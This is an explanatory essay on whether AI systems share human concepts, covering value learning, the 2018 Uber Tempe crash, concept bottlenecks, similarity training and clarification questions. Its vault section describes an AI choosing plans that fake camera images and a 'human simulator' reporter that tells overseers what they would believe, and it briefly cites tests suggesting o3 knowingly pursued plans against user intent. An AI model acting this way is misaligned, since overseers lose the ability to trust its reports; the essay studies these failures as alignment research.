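Rane and colleagues call concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, which suggests that a machine without it can't learn our values at all. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that the dependence is a matter of degree. Their agents repeatedly chose among short descriptions of actions and received rewards based on people's moral judgements. Each agent used a fixed table of how similar the actions were, taken from a language model, to guess the value of actions it hadn't tried.

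The more closely an agent's table matched people's own judgements of similarity, the faster it learned and the fewer harmful actions it took while learning. This held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness. For example, suppose someone tells a robot off for stealing sweets. The robot will leave purses alone if it groups what it did with stealing a purse, but if it groups the theft with buying sweets, it may stop buying sweets and steal the purse. It could still learn not to steal purses from a second telling-off, so a poor match makes learning slower and more dangerous, but not impossible. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful "although not sufficient".

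Another objection is that a machine may need to learn people's values before it can learn their concepts. Miles (2022) makes it in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a note in *Robert Miles's Shortform*. The note criticizes a proposal for AI systems that would learn only human concepts. Such a system would answer factual questions about a plan, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and people would use their own values to decide whether to go ahead. Miles replies that a plan may lead to situations so strange that people's concepts no longer clearly apply. People then revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. A system that had learned only from factual questions could not predict those revisions.

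Suppose a plan replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy. A jeweller who wants a stone to sell may say that the diamond is still on the pedestal, while someone who inherited it from their grandmother may say that it is gone. The two could have agreed about every diamond they had seen before. People faced the same kind of choice when aeroplanes arrived and they had to decide whether owning land included owning the air above it.

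Miles's argument is not a proof, and it concerns cases far from anything in the training data. Nobody needs to know what Alice values to understand what "unlocked" means. But the objection does defeat the idea that a machine could finish learning our concepts before it starts learning our values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which fits the objection better than two separate stages would. A robot can learn what a diamond is before it knows anything about the family, but to judge whether a perfect copy would be an acceptable replacement, it has to find out why they kept the original.

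## When does a mismatch of concepts become dangerous?

An agent that mistakes green Anjou pears for unripe ones wastes a few pears, and somebody will probably notice. The robot that dropped tins on the eggs did only slightly more damage. Yet Rane and colleagues call the differences between people's concepts and those of AI systems "potentially catastrophic".

1. People direct agents through human concepts.
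2. An agent's concept can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing, because the two agree on the cases that come up in training and testing.
3. Agents that work with less supervision, or search harder for good results, meet more cases where the two concepts disagree.
4. Some mistakes in those cases are very costly or impossible to undo.
5. So an agent can seem to share our concepts and still do serious harm while competently carrying out what it takes to be its task.

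The first premise is true of most agents people want. A chess program is an exception, because the rules of chess define winning exactly and a designer can write them down. Nobody can write down exact rules for "clean the kitchen". Sinha and colleagues point out that people who give this instruction expect, without saying so, that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia. It also shouldn't give a baby whole blueberries or put a blanket over a heater, and Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list every such rule. People have to rely on the robot to have concepts like *clean* and *safe for a baby*, and to draw the usual inferences from them.

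### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

A fatal road accident is a good test of the other premises. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

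The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the category to predict the object's path. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It treated anything in the "other" category as standing still. It assigned no particular goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it might still predict that they would cross if it had tracked their movement and kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

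It never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
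| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the woman's category, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, and did not place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm and to let the human operator take over. After that second, the software could no longer prevent a collision within its braking limits, so the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown instead of hard braking. The operator had been looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

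### Which concept was missing?

Rane and colleagues attribute the woman's death to the software lacking the concept of people crossing a road where there is no crosswalk. They are partly right, since the designers hadn't built the software to expect pedestrians to jaywalk. But that gap alone would not necessarily have caused the crash, because the software could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB isn't entirely clear about why it didn't. In one passage of its report, it blames the lack of a crosswalk, while in another it says that the software could identify pedestrians but that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

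Uber's software also seems to have lacked a more basic concept, *object*, which Carey counts among those that children start with. Part of having this concept is keeping track of a thing while changing one's mind about what it is, which the software couldn't do. Someone who sees a dim shape at night, and takes it first for a car and then for a bicycle, still sees one thing moving steadily across the road.

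The car would probably have narrowly missed the woman it killed if the software had predicted that she would keep crossing the road. By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Braking within the software's own limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres, including 26 metres travelled while the braking built up to full strength. The software didn't need to recognise her as a pedestrian to predict that she would keep crossing.

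Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran its own simulation using sensor data from the crash and a September 2018 version of the software. Uber said that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which change mattered most.

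The software's concepts brought the car into an emergency, but several other failures made it fatal. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It did not include the software's concepts in the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the state's lax oversight of testing.

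### Was the mismatch hidden?

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, which seems to support the second premise, that a mismatch can escape notice through extensive testing. However, operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. When an operator takes over because someone steps into the road, this also prevents the accident that would have revealed the problem, so a good safety record may have partly reflected the operators' concept of a pedestrian rather than the software's.

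The second premise is best read as a claim about what a clean record can show. None of the CoinRun agent's training levels could reveal its mistake. At Uber, cases that could reveal the problem did come up, but the company hadn't designed the software to handle them and relied on operators to do so. Someone could have found the gap without waiting for a crash by asking how the software predicted a person's movements in the middle of a block.

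### How supervision changes the risk

Autonomy can make a mismatch more dangerous without making it any larger. A simple formula for expected harm separates the factors:

$$\text{harm} = n \times r \times (1 - c) \times L$$

Here $n$ is the number of decisions, $r$ is the share the agent gets wrong because its concept differs from the intended one, $c$ is the chance that someone or something catches the error in time, and $L$ is the average loss from an error not caught in time.

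Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 household robots each make 1,000 decisions a day that depend on the concept *safe for a baby*, and that they get 1 in 100,000 wrong. Together they will make 100 such errors a day. If parents stay nearby and catch 99 per cent of them, one error a day gets through. If parents come to trust the robots, leave the room and catch only half, 50 get through, even though the robots' concept hasn't changed.

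Uber had reduced $c$ in several ways. The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between commands from the two systems. That left one operator to catch the software's errors, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of relying on automation. If that is right, an agent's good performance in ordinary cases makes people worse at catching its errors in unusual ones.

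The fourth premise, that errors can do serious harm, depends on the job. If the shopkeeper's agent files a complaint in the wrong folder, somebody can move it back. The harm from a crash or a child choking can't be undone so easily. Sinha and colleagues add that mistakes about the meaning of a situation often take longer to cause harm than collisions do. A blanket left on a heater may not catch fire for an hour, which gives people time to step in if they notice it.

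### The diamond in the vault

Uber's car came across a person it misclassified just by driving around, without searching for such cases. An agent that searches through many possible plans can reach them much sooner, because a plan that exploits a mistake in how people judge results may look better than any plan that doesn't.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this danger with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions and predicts what a camera in the room would show after each one. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, and another part of the system learns to imitate their judgements. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted pictures that part rates highest.

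The people want the diamond to be safe, but they can judge only whether it looks safe on camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a million possible plans, 5 would stop an expert thief and 20 would leave a picture of the diamond in front of the camera whatever happened to the real one. A plan chosen at random from the whole million would fake the picture only 20 times in a million. But if the system chooses at random among the 25 plans that give a perfect picture, it will choose a fake 80 per cent of the time. Extra cameras would make faking harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because the system would still be searching for plans that look right on every camera. The attacking program found KataGo's blind spot for rings by this kind of search.

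The system has to predict what the camera will show, so if a plan tampers with the camera, the system's internal state must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine training a "reporter", a part that reads this internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is really there. People would train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it would also answer truthfully about scenes they can't follow.

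The reporter might learn either of two things. A *direct translator* converts the system's own picture of the world into human terms. For example, the system might keep track of what is at every point in space, and the reporter would look up which point contains the diamond and say whether it lies inside the vault. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Let $d(x)$ and $h(x)$ be their answers about scene $x$. In training, people choose scenes that they understand, so

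$$d(x) = h(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in training.}$$

Both reporters get the same training score, just as the two goals in CoinRun produced the same reward. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator still reports it as there.

Labelling mistakes would favour the wrong reporter. If the trainers mislabel 30 of 10,000 scenes, a perfect direct translator will score 9,970, while a perfect human simulator will make the same mistakes as the trainers and score 10,000.

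One might try to detect a human simulator by checking whether engineers can easily adapt it to predict other things about people, such as how sure they are of their answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* argues that a scrambled human simulator could pass this check because it would be hard to adapt to anything. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the system's picture of the world, even a scrambled simulator could be simpler than the direct translator, so preferring simple reporters wouldn't rule it out.

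The human simulator is a possible outcome, but not necessarily a likely one. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can conceive of one way it would fail. They find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, and say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a direct translator or a human simulator. Their example also assumes a system that reasons much more tidily than real networks do. Still, training on human judgement has already rewarded appearances on a small scale, as with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

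The vault example matters for the whole argument because asking the agent is one of the main ways to catch a mismatch. The system in the vault has information about where the diamond is. The mismatch is in what counts as a correct answer for the reporter, which might be *what is true* or *what a person would think is true*. If it is the second, the reporter will repeat people's mistakes when they most need it to correct them.

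### Capable systems already understand us

The strongest objection is that an agent clever enough to be very dangerous would also be clever enough to know what people mean. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticizes stories in which an AI system told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The stories treat dopamine as pure pleasure. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore asks why anyone would call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

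The second part of the objection is that such a machine would know its own reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers told it that the drip was one of these errors, it would have good reason to believe them. Loosemore argues that the story works only if the machine answers "I don't care", and that people expect this answer because they imagine a machine with explicit goals and rigid logic.

He describes an alternative in which a system reaches conclusions by satisfying as many weak constraints as it can, none of which is decisive on its own. He expects its motives to work the same way. Everything it knows about happiness, including that people hate being tied down, would then affect what it tries to do, so one badly written goal couldn't override the rest.

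Today's language models are much closer to this design than to rigid logic, and they distinguish a forced drip from what people mean by happiness. Loosemore's objection therefore defeats the crudest version of the second premise, in which a highly intelligent machine badly misunderstands an everyday word, but it is less effective against subtler mistakes. Many weak constraints give protection when they fail independently. If a concept depends on 11 independent cues and each is wrong one time in ten, most of them will be wrong together only about 3 times in 10,000. But cues learned from the same examples can easily fail together. The household robot might judge fragility by whether an object is shiny, clinks and is kept in the china cupboard, and it would then treat an egg as sturdy because an egg fails all three tests.

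Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes a more careful argument from GPT-4. He distinguishes an AI system that understands human values but might lie or say nothing about them from one that people can use to find out how good or bad an outcome is. He argues that GPT-4 was already close to the second, since it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended instead of what they literally said. He takes this as evidence that specifying what people want is easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned about advanced AI, used to suggest.

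Barnett seems right about ordinary outcomes, but his standard has the same problem as the vault example when people can't fully follow the outcome. He asks for judgements about as good as an average person's, and a human simulator would meet that standard while approving any plan that an average person would wrongly approve. The standard is good enough for checking one proposed plan that people understand, but not necessarily for choosing the highest-scoring plan out of a million.

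### Understanding and caring

Barnett says that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about human values, so the best-known reply to Loosemore could still be right. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2013 that a system can understand exactly what people want and still not pursue it. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes compares this with evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraception.

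As Barnett reads it, Bensinger's reply is often misunderstood. Bensinger was imagining a machine that cares a great deal about the goal its programmers gave it, not one that ignores it. But the programmers wrote that goal with an imperfect grasp of what people value. When the machine later comes to understand human values better than they did, the original goal still determines what it does.

On this reading, an agent can have the right concept in its knowledge and the wrong one in its goal. Someone could give the CoinRun agent a complete account of what coins are, and it might still run to the right. Better understanding corrects the agent's knowledge, but it corrects the goal only if something connects the goal to the improved concept. Loosemore expects his alternative design to provide that connection, because it uses the same machinery for thinking and motivation. METR's tests of o3 are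 evidence against relying on this, since they suggest that a model can know its plan goes against the user's intention and pursue it anyway.

Bensinger's reply is also less convincing than it was. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that understanding to shape the machines' goals. Language models learned to understand language much earlier. Developers can now start with a model that already has a good concept of honesty or harm, so they don't have to write the concept down, but they still have to make the model act on it.

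### Which premises better models weaken

The strongest reason to doubt the second premise is that models are improving. A current vision-language model has very probably learned that people cross roads in the middle of a block, and that someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. Gaps as plain as those in Uber's software should become rarer as agents use this kind of knowledge. But a reward still can't distinguish two goals that earn the same score, however much the agent has learned. Better models may also make the problem of the vault harder, because a human simulator has to predict what people believe, and models keep getting better at that.

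The first premise is likely to apply more widely as agents become more capable. People give a weak agent narrow commands that they can check, but they give a strong one requests like "look after the house while we're away", which depend much more on how the agent understands concepts.

The third premise is also stronger because people give capable agents longer tasks with less supervision, and those agents can search through more plans. Developers have some control over this. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that nobody needs to build systems that pursue long-term aims as hard as possible, and that systems which follow instructions in safe ways can tolerate much larger errors in their motives. This argument is a good reason to avoid systems like the one in the vault, but it would have helped less in Tempe, where the software had no far-reaching aims and was only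 trying to follow a planned route smoothly.

The fourth premise depends mainly on what people let agents do. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. A car at that speed has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and allowed its own software to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. These precautions would protect a person in the road even if the software still mistook that person for a bicycle.

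## How can agents be taught human concepts?

Developers can correct an agent's concepts by making it decide using concepts that people have named, training it on people's judgements of which things are alike, or having it agree with a person on what they mean by a word. A lower speed limit, by contrast, makes a self-driving car's mistakes less harmful without correcting the concept behind them.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

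A concept bottleneck splits a network in two. The first half, $g$, turns the input $x$ into a list of scores for concepts that people have named. The second half, $f$, makes the decision from that list alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Suppose the household robot has scores for *fragile* and *heavy*, and is about to throw a vase into a box. Its owner can check whether the score for *fragile* is low, which means the robot hasn't recognised that the vase is fragile, or high, which means it has but the second half of the network gave the score too little weight. The owner can also correct a wrong score and see whether the robot still throws the vase.

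*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents like this for nine Atari games. The agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen. Fixed formulas then compute relations between them, such as distance and speed, and a small neural network learns to choose moves from these relations. Finally, a program converts the network into a decision tree that people can read. In a skiing game, for example, one branch steers right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier. With some expert guidance, these agents scored at least as well as ordinary ones in all nine games.

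Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut through a decision tree that compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. After they deleted the opponent from the list of objects, the resulting agents could play both the ordinary game and a version with an invisible opponent.

The bottleneck made the shortcut easy to see and remove, but didn't prevent it, because *the opponent's paddle* is itself a human concept. Named concepts also make it easier to write a better reward. In Kangaroo, the researchers added a reward based on the mother's distance from her joey, and the agents completed the level instead of staying on the bottom floor to punch monkeys.

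Someone has to choose the concepts, though, and a list of objects leaves out things that matter, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man. Delfosse and colleagues also took their objects from the game's memory, where the positions are almost perfect. When they hid 5 per cent of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels, agents that kept the neural network learned about as well as before in every game but Kangaroo. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), replaces the ready-made list with a component that learns, without labels, to find objects. A kitchen robot would need something similar, because it has no ready-made list of where the eggs are.

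### Information that leaks past the names

In those game-playing agents, fixed formulas calculate each relation, so the score named *distance* always measures distance. If a network learns to calculate the scores instead, they can carry information unrelated to their names.

Suppose the robot's only named concept is *fragile*, and it has to put wine glasses in the cupboard and eggs in the fridge. Both are fragile, so knowing that an object is fragile isn't enough to decide where it goes. But the first half of the network could learn to give wine glasses a score of 0.99 and eggs a score of 0.8, and the second half could learn to use the 0.8 as a signal for the fridge. Anyone who checks the scores will count both as correct. If the robot then gives some quail eggs a score of 0.1 and its owner corrects this to 1, the robot will put them in the cupboard with the glasses.

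Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if its learned score $\hat{C}$ reveals more about the right decision $Y$ than the true concept $C$ does:

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y).$$

If there are equal numbers of glasses and eggs, knowing that an object is fragile gives 0 bits of information about where it belongs, while the robot's score gives 1 bit. A score can also leak information about another concept on the list.

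Their example is a system that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of those concepts, so the aggressiveness score may also encode the system's estimate of spread. If a doctor then corrects that score, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

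One remedy is to train the two halves separately and round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. This stops the leak, but the robot can no longer tell where the eggs go. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) objects in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a ban on leakage makes systems inaccurate. He would allow some leakage, as long as developers also train the system to decide well after someone has corrected all its concepts. He adds that even a system without leaks can't fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete. That claim seems too strong for a system that rounds its scores. Its decisions may be poor, but they follow from the concepts on the list, and a person can see what is missing. For the robot, the better solution is to add *perishable* to the list.

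A system can score concepts well and still leak extra information through those scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that takes the concepts least relevant to the task and tries to predict the right decision from them, once using the true labels and once using the system's scores. If the scores predict it better, they contain information beyond the concepts.

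### Learning what "left of" means in a game

Writing a formula for each concept avoids leaks, but even a simple relation can need a different formula in each setting. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player is left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform, because otherwise the player can't reach it by walking right. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver even if they are at different depths. In Skiing, "left of" means that the skier is left of the midpoint between the next two flags.

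GRAIL learns these meanings. The agent follows rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, a small network receives the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the relation holds. Reward alone might not teach the network anything a person would call "left of", so a language model first writes a general version as a short piece of code. Training then lowers the total loss

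$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \left(1 - k\,\frac{t}{T}\right) w\, L_{\text{concept}}.$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent earns more reward, and $t$ is the current step out of $T$. The extra term moves the agent's concept towards the language model's version. $w$ sets the term's initial weight, and $k$ sets how much of that weight is gone by the end. With $w = 0.3$ and $k = 1$, the weight is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end.

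To measure the disagreement, Shindo and colleagues compare the two versions at 2,401 offsets spread evenly over a grid. If the language model's version gives $m_i$ at offset $i$ and the agent's gives $v_i$, then for one relation

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{2401}\sum_{i}\left[m_i \ln v_i + (1-m_i)\ln(1-v_i)\right].$$

If the language model's version gives 1 at an offset, the agent adds 0.11 to the sum when its own value there is 0.9, and 2.30 when its own value is 0.1.

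The agents' training began with simplified games that had no enemies and rewarded only high-level achievements, such as reaching the joey. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Where the relations come from | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts wrote them | 3,683 | 983 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's version as it stands | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's version as it stands | 910 | 559 |
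| GRAIL with GPT-4o's version | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude's version | 3,625 | 981 |
| No relations (ordinary network) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, neither reward nor the language model was much use alone, but together they nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, reward alone did almost as well as anything else, so the language model matters much more in some games than in others.

### Better scores, different concepts

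The agent's scores in Kangaroo rose as its concepts moved away from the language model's version. If that version represented the human meaning, this would be a problem, because the agent would be doing better by moving away from the concept people use.

In Kangaroo, Claude's version of "left of a ladder" covered almost the whole height of the screen, and GPT-4o's covered too thin a strip of each floor. The learned version followed the platforms, as the experts' did. So by moving away from the language model's version, the agent came closer to what a person playing the game would mean.

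The Skiing result is less clear. The agent learned that "left of a flag" means to the left of it and slightly uphill, where a skier has to start steering. Shindo and colleagues count this as a successful adaptation. But a spectator would also say that a skier was left of the flag when level with it, so the agent may have learned something closer to *time to steer right*.

Some learned concepts were wrong even though the agents earned reasonable scores. One version of "left of a ladder" also applied to places beside a different ladder on another platform. A version of "on a ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching the joey there earns so much. These mistakes typically appeared when $w$ was too low. People can't distinguish them from useful adaptations by score alone, so someone has to look at a map of where each concept applies.

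Shindo and colleagues then froze the concepts, put the enemies back and trained an ordinary network to share control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's version of the concepts had the highest average score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for agents with the experts' concepts. In Seaquest, agents with the experts' concepts had the highest score, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of six divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o's version completed that rescue about once per game.

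The ordinary network may explain part of this, because the agent can use it to earn points by fighting enemies without using the named concepts. So an agent can have a good concept of *left of a ladder* and still not climb to the joey. But the agents with the experts' concepts also had such a network, so the learned concepts were probably less suited to the goal in Kangaroo than the experts' concepts. GRAIL also learns only what the relations mean, and is given the list of relations, the rules and the objects' positions.

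### Teaching by similarity

Developers can change how a network groups things in general, instead of naming concepts one by one. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found that a network placed lizards near plants, also tried to correct such errors using people's choices of which item in a set is the odd one out.

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because of details like the background colour. The networks could be trained directly on human choices, but the available choices cover fewer than 2,000 photographs, and a large network trained on so few soon fits them too closely and loses many of its other skills.

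Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the human choices to train a "teacher". They left a large vision network unchanged and learned only a simple transformation of its output, which brought its choices close to the limit that human disagreement allows. They then formed 10 million sets of three from a collection of over a million other photographs and had the teacher judge them. For each set, the teacher gives a probability $p_i$ that each picture is the odd one out. Other networks, the students, learn to make their own probabilities $q_i$ match by lowering

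$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the teacher gives the starfish 0.8 and the cat and the fox 0.1 each, while a student gives the starfish 0.2, the cat 0.6 and the fox 0.2. The loss is 0.86, and it falls to 0 when the student matches the teacher exactly.

The students improved most on sets of broadly different things. Their agreement with the majority's choices rose from at most 57 per cent to between 66 and 69 per cent, higher than people's agreement with one another. This is possible because the test counts the majority's choice as correct, and a network trained on many people's choices can match it more often than a typical person does. The students also became less certain about the sets that people took longer to judge. After training, their representations of lizards were close to those of other animals.

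The training also helped with ordinary tasks. When networks had to learn new categories from a single picture of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. All the networks also got better at recognising members of a category that were unlike those they had trained on, a test that exposes reliance on shortcuts.

But general similarity can be the wrong thing for an agent with a particular job to learn. Suppose people must pick the odd one out of an egg, a wine glass and a tin of soup. With no purpose in mind, many would pick the glass because the other two are food. Someone packing a bag would pick the tin because the other two break easily. A robot trained on the first kind of answer would group eggs with tins, the mistake that broke the eggs. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context and that people's judgements vary between individuals and cultures. They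 tested how networks judge pictures, not how agents act, but Wynn and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents learn people's values faster when they judge similarity more as people do.

### Asking what someone means

If an agent doesn't know the purpose, it can ask, and a person can explain it in one sentence. The agent can also try to infer from someone's actions how they picture a situation, but asking is often quicker.

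Language models have rarely asked for clarification when a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film. When Su and Cardie asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When they simply put the questions to the models, none asked for clarification more than about 5 per cent of the time. Giving the models relevant passages to read made them ask even less.

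The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. Agents with tools have a similar weakness. In earlier research described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), they tended to make up a missing detail, such as a date, instead of asking for it.

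Asking about everything would be no better. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants and to improve what it does next. Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the intended meaning $M$:

$$\text{gain} = H(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(M \mid \text{answer})\right],$$

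where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If the robot thinks it equally likely that the family counts an old hardback as fragile or as sturdy, asking gains 1 bit. If the book will go in the same padded box either way, the question gains just as much information but isn't worth asking.

When the answer would settle what to do, a simple rule is to ask if

$$(1-p)\,L > a,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent's best guess is right, $L$ is the cost of a mistake and $a$ is the cost of interrupting someone. With invented costs of 10 for a damaged book and 1 for a question, the robot should ask when it is 50 per cent sure, but not when it is 95 per cent sure.

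An agent must also ask for the right fact. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants one figure from a company's accounts when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The agent should ask which year the user means. The paper describes a method for training a model to recognise such cases and ask for the detail that distinguishes between the possible answers.

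Asking questions helps when the agent is unsure about a case, but not when it is confidently wrong. The robot that learned *glass or china* would be nearly certain that eggs aren't fragile, so by the rule above it would drop the tins without asking.

### Repairing a concept in conversation

In those cases, a person has to notice the mistake and explain it. If a client tells a design agent to make a poster "less childish", the agent may replace the cartoons the client liked and keep the colours they hated. Subramonyam and colleagues therefore propose that the agent show how it is interpreting a request, for example by listing the features it associates with "appealing to a five-year-old" and the weight it gives each.

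They group corrections to an interpretation by what each one changes. Some add facts about the situation, as when the client says that people will see the poster from across a school hallway. Others change how the agent thinks about the task, as when the client compares the poster to a children's museum instead of a birthday party. The most direct corrections change the interpretation itself, as when the client tells the agent to put readability before novelty. If the client can't yet say what is wrong, comparing two versions makes more sense than starting to change things. After each correction, the client and the agent check whether it worked and whether it spoiled anything that was already right.

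In one of their examples, software that writes quiz questions for teachers has trouble picking out what matters in a text. It might treat a name as important because the name appears often, while the teacher cares about how energy passes from one thing to another. Under their proposal, the software would list the criteria it uses to judge importance. The teacher would remove name frequency from the list, say what students should be able to explain, and give causes more weight.

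This method fits how people repair misunderstandings, but nobody has tested it. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from research on human thinking and an analysis of existing interfaces. They illustrated it by reinterpreting problems that users had reported with three earlier systems, including the quiz software. They acknowledge that they don't know whether a difference in concepts caused those problems or whether their corrections would have solved them. The list the agent shows may also not reflect what drives its behaviour, which is a serious limitation because agents often act against concepts they can explain. The teacher could test this by deleting a feature from the list and checking whether the questions change.

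### What each approach costs and guarantees

| Approach | Main cost | Scale | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts with fixed formulas | Experts' time, and a reliable way to detect objects | Small worlds whose important features people can list | Decisions depend only on the listed concepts, though perhaps on the wrong one |
| Named concepts learned with a language model's help | Training in each new setting, and someone to inspect the results | Tested on spatial relations in three games | No guarantee that a concept keeps its human meaning |
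| Human similarity judgements | Millions of choices, which many networks can then reuse | Over a million photographs | No guarantee about any one concept or action |
| Questions and corrections | The user's attention, every time | Any word, but one conversation at a time | At most, agreement on the cases that came up |

Named concepts with fixed formulas give the strongest guarantee, but they only work in settings simple enough for someone to write the formulas. Similarity training covers far more of the world and requires no effort from users, so it is a good starting point for an agent that has to recognise unfamiliar things. Only a conversation can settle a meaning that depends on the user's current purpose, such as whether a jam jar counts as fragile for a trip in the van.

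The methods can also make up for some of one another's weaknesses. A household robot could start from a network trained on people's similarity judgments, use a visible score for *fragile* when it packs, and ask about anything with a middling score. If it gave eggs a score of 0.1, it still wouldn't ask about them, but the family could find the mistake by showing it a few things from the fridge and reading the scores before it unpacks any shopping.
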